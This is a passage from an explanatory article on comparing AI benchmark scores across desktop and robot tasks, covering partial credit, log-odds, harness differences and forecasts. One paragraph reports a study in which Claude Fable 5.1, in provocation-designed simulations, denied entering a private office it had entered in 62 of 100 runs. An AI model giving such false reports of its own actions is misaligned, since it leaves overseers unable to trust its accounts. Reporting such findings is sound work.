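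The test set-up can affect a model's score. In the study of an unexpected robot policy described earlier, Zhang and colleagues measured 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 29.8% in Anthropic's table. Dual Exam's 42 manipulation tasks may also come from RoboDojo, since the number of tasks and the type of arm match, and GPT-6 Astra scored 7.1 there. These differences are too large to ignore when comparing scores from separate sources, but they are smaller than Claude Fable 5.2's 35-point lead over GPT-6 Astra within Anthropic's own test.

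Anthropic's launch text also says that Claude Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Those systems were usually prepared differently. RoboDojo supplies 100 demonstrations for each of 34 training tasks, while Anthropic reports that Claude's robot skills improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on.

RoboDojo's official leaderboard has stricter rules. A verified entry needs three simulated runs with different random seeds, tests on three types of physical robot, a check on hidden layouts, public videos, and the release of the trained model and its code. A company that keeps its model private can't qualify. Anthropic's score is still informative, but outsiders can't check it in the same way.

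### Does the gap show that robots are harder?

The 24.4-point gap comes from one model on two unrelated tests. It combines any difference between computers and robots with differences in task difficulty, harness and scoring. How much these can matter is clear from GPT-6 Astra, which has taken several pairs of tests:

| Digital test | Physical test | Digital score | Physical score | Digital lead |
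|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLWorld, computer tasks | ICLWorld, simulated robot | 75.5 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial | RoboDojo Sim | 79.5 | 29.8 | 49.7 |
| Dual Exam, desktop | Dual Exam, manipulation | 5.6 | 7.1 | −1.5 |
| Dual Exam, whole digital domain | Dual Exam, whole physical domain | 26.0 | 34.6 | −8.6 |

The model scores about 50 points higher on computer tasks than on physical tasks in both ICLWorld and Anthropic's table, but slightly higher on physical tasks in Dual Exam. ICLWorld deserves the most weight because it uses the same interface for both domains, but even its tasks are not matched for difficulty.

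Partial credit makes the gap in Anthropic's table harder to interpret, because the desktop completion rate depends on how much credit the unfinished tasks earned:

completion rate = (partial score − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the average credit for an unfinished task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on its unfinished OSWorld 2.0 tasks. With that value, Claude Fable 5.2 would have finished 81% of its desktop tasks, well above its robot score. At 80%, it would have finished only 46.5%, and if the robot score is a success rate, the model would be ahead on robots. The order changes when *u* is about 70%. That is far more than earlier agents earned, but stronger agents may well come closer to finishing the tasks they fail.

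### Did robot skill improve faster?

Between the two Fable models, the desktop score rose by 5.8 points and the robot score by 37.3. Elapsed time can't explain the gap between these gains, because both cover the same two releases. Luck in individual episodes can't explain it either, provided Anthropic ran roughly as many episodes as RoboDojo's standard 2,100.

However, points are a poor measure of improvement near the top of a scale. Claude Fable 5.1 could have gained at most 16.5 points on OSWorld, less than half of what Claude Fable 5.2 gained on RoboDojo. In the item response formula with a slope of 1, a one-unit increase in capability raises a score of 50% by 23 points but a score of 88% by only 7.

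Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, correct for this if the scores are success rates. RoboDojo's log-odds rose from −0.96 to 0.61, a gain of 1.58, and OSWorld's rose from 1.62 to 2.12, a gain of 0.50. On this scale, the robot gain is about three times the desktop gain, instead of more than six times.

But the OSWorld calculation isn't valid as it stands, because partial credit is not a probability. A task that is 89.3% done does not have 8 to 1 odds of success. We first have to convert the partial scores to completion rates. The table does this for three assumed values of *u*, using the same value for both models.

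| Average credit for unfinished tasks | Completed by Fable 5.1 | Completed by Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 71% | 81% | 10 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 59% | 73% | 14.5 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 17.5% | 46.5% | 29 | 1.41 |

The robot gain of 1.58 is more than twice the desktop gain at 43% or 60%, but almost the same at 80%. The robot score therefore probably improved faster, but Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the desktop completion rates.

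Comparing one pair of models also gives little evidence of the long-term trend. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, covers a longer period in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It reports that since September, the leading system's rating has improved about as much every five weeks as it did every five months over the previous two years.

Playground goes further and says robot skill is "outrunning" coding skill. Across 21 language models, a model's average rank on 13 coding benchmarks predicts its robot rating fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The newest leaders rate higher than their coding results predict, GPT-6.2 Astra by 382 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 190. GPT-6.2 Astra stays far above the trend whichever coding benchmark Playground uses, and also when Playground accounts for general intelligence scores.

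This is good evidence that the latest models are unusually strong at robot control for their coding ability, but weaker evidence that one skill is growing faster than the other. Playground measures coding as an average percentile, which can't exceed 100 and depends on how the other models do, while a robot rating has no upper limit. The rise from 79 for GPT-6 Astra to 86 for GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect a small or a large improvement in coding.

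In the robot rating, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so a 382-point lead means about nine-to-one odds. Like RoboArena's rankings, the rating doesn't show how often a model succeeds.

Playground believes that AI companies are now fine-tuning their models for robots, although it says that public results cannot identify the cause of the jump. Anthropic reported progress on tasks that Claude was not explicitly trained for, which is compatible with Playground's view because training on some robot tasks could help with others. But if robot training caused the jump, the jump would be better evidence of where developers spent their effort than of which domain is easier.

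### What the score implies for physical robots

RoboDojo also has 18 physical tasks, six on each of three robots, with ten trials per task. Three people score every trial without knowing which system they are watching. The developers chose not to match these tasks to the simulated ones, so nobody can convert 64.9% in simulation into an expected physical score. The SIMPLER experiments showed that a simulator may rank systems correctly on one physical task and badly on another.

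Playground reports much lower results on physical robots. The top language model completes about 10% of the hardest real-robot tasks in the RoboDojo-RC test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground calculates that within a year the success rate would reach about 90% at the pace since September, but only about 25% at the pace of the past two years. Because the forecast depends so much on three months of data, it is a weak basis for planning.

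A task score also leaves out how a robot behaves while it works. In the simulated household and office situations that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office that it knew or suspected it had entered in 62 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in use. RoboDojo and OSWorld would not necessarily detect such a false report if the task succeeded.

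Tests with other robots would show whether the improvement is general. Artificial Analysis has previewed one benchmark with physical robot arms and another in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. If Claude Fable 5.2 also did far better than Claude Fable 5.1 on both, its RoboDojo gain would probably not be specific to that test.

### A checklist, and one claim rewritten

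Anyone writing or reading a comparison between domains can check the following:

- Which model versions and harnesses produced the scores, and who ran the tests?
- Does each score count finished tasks, or does it include partial credit?
- How many tasks and episodes are behind it, and how wide is the interval?
- If there is an overall score, who chose the weights, and does the ranking survive different ones?
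- Do the domains share a reference point, such as the same interface or human results on the same tasks?
- If the claim is about speed, do the gains cover the same period, and does the conclusion hold in both points and log-odds?
- Did the robot or car operate in simulation or in the physical world, and has anyone checked that the test predicts the use in question?

Suppose a headline reads: "AI has nearly mastered computers and will soon master robots, with scores of 89% and 65%." It treats partial credit as mastery and a simulation as the physical world, and it turns one model's improvement into a forecast. The evidence supports a longer version:

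In tests Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 earned 89.3% of the available credit on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of desktop work, up from 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo's tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, up from 27.6%. The newer model is much better at the robot tasks and gained more points there than on desktop work. The scores do not show how many desktop tasks it finished or how well it would control a physical robot.
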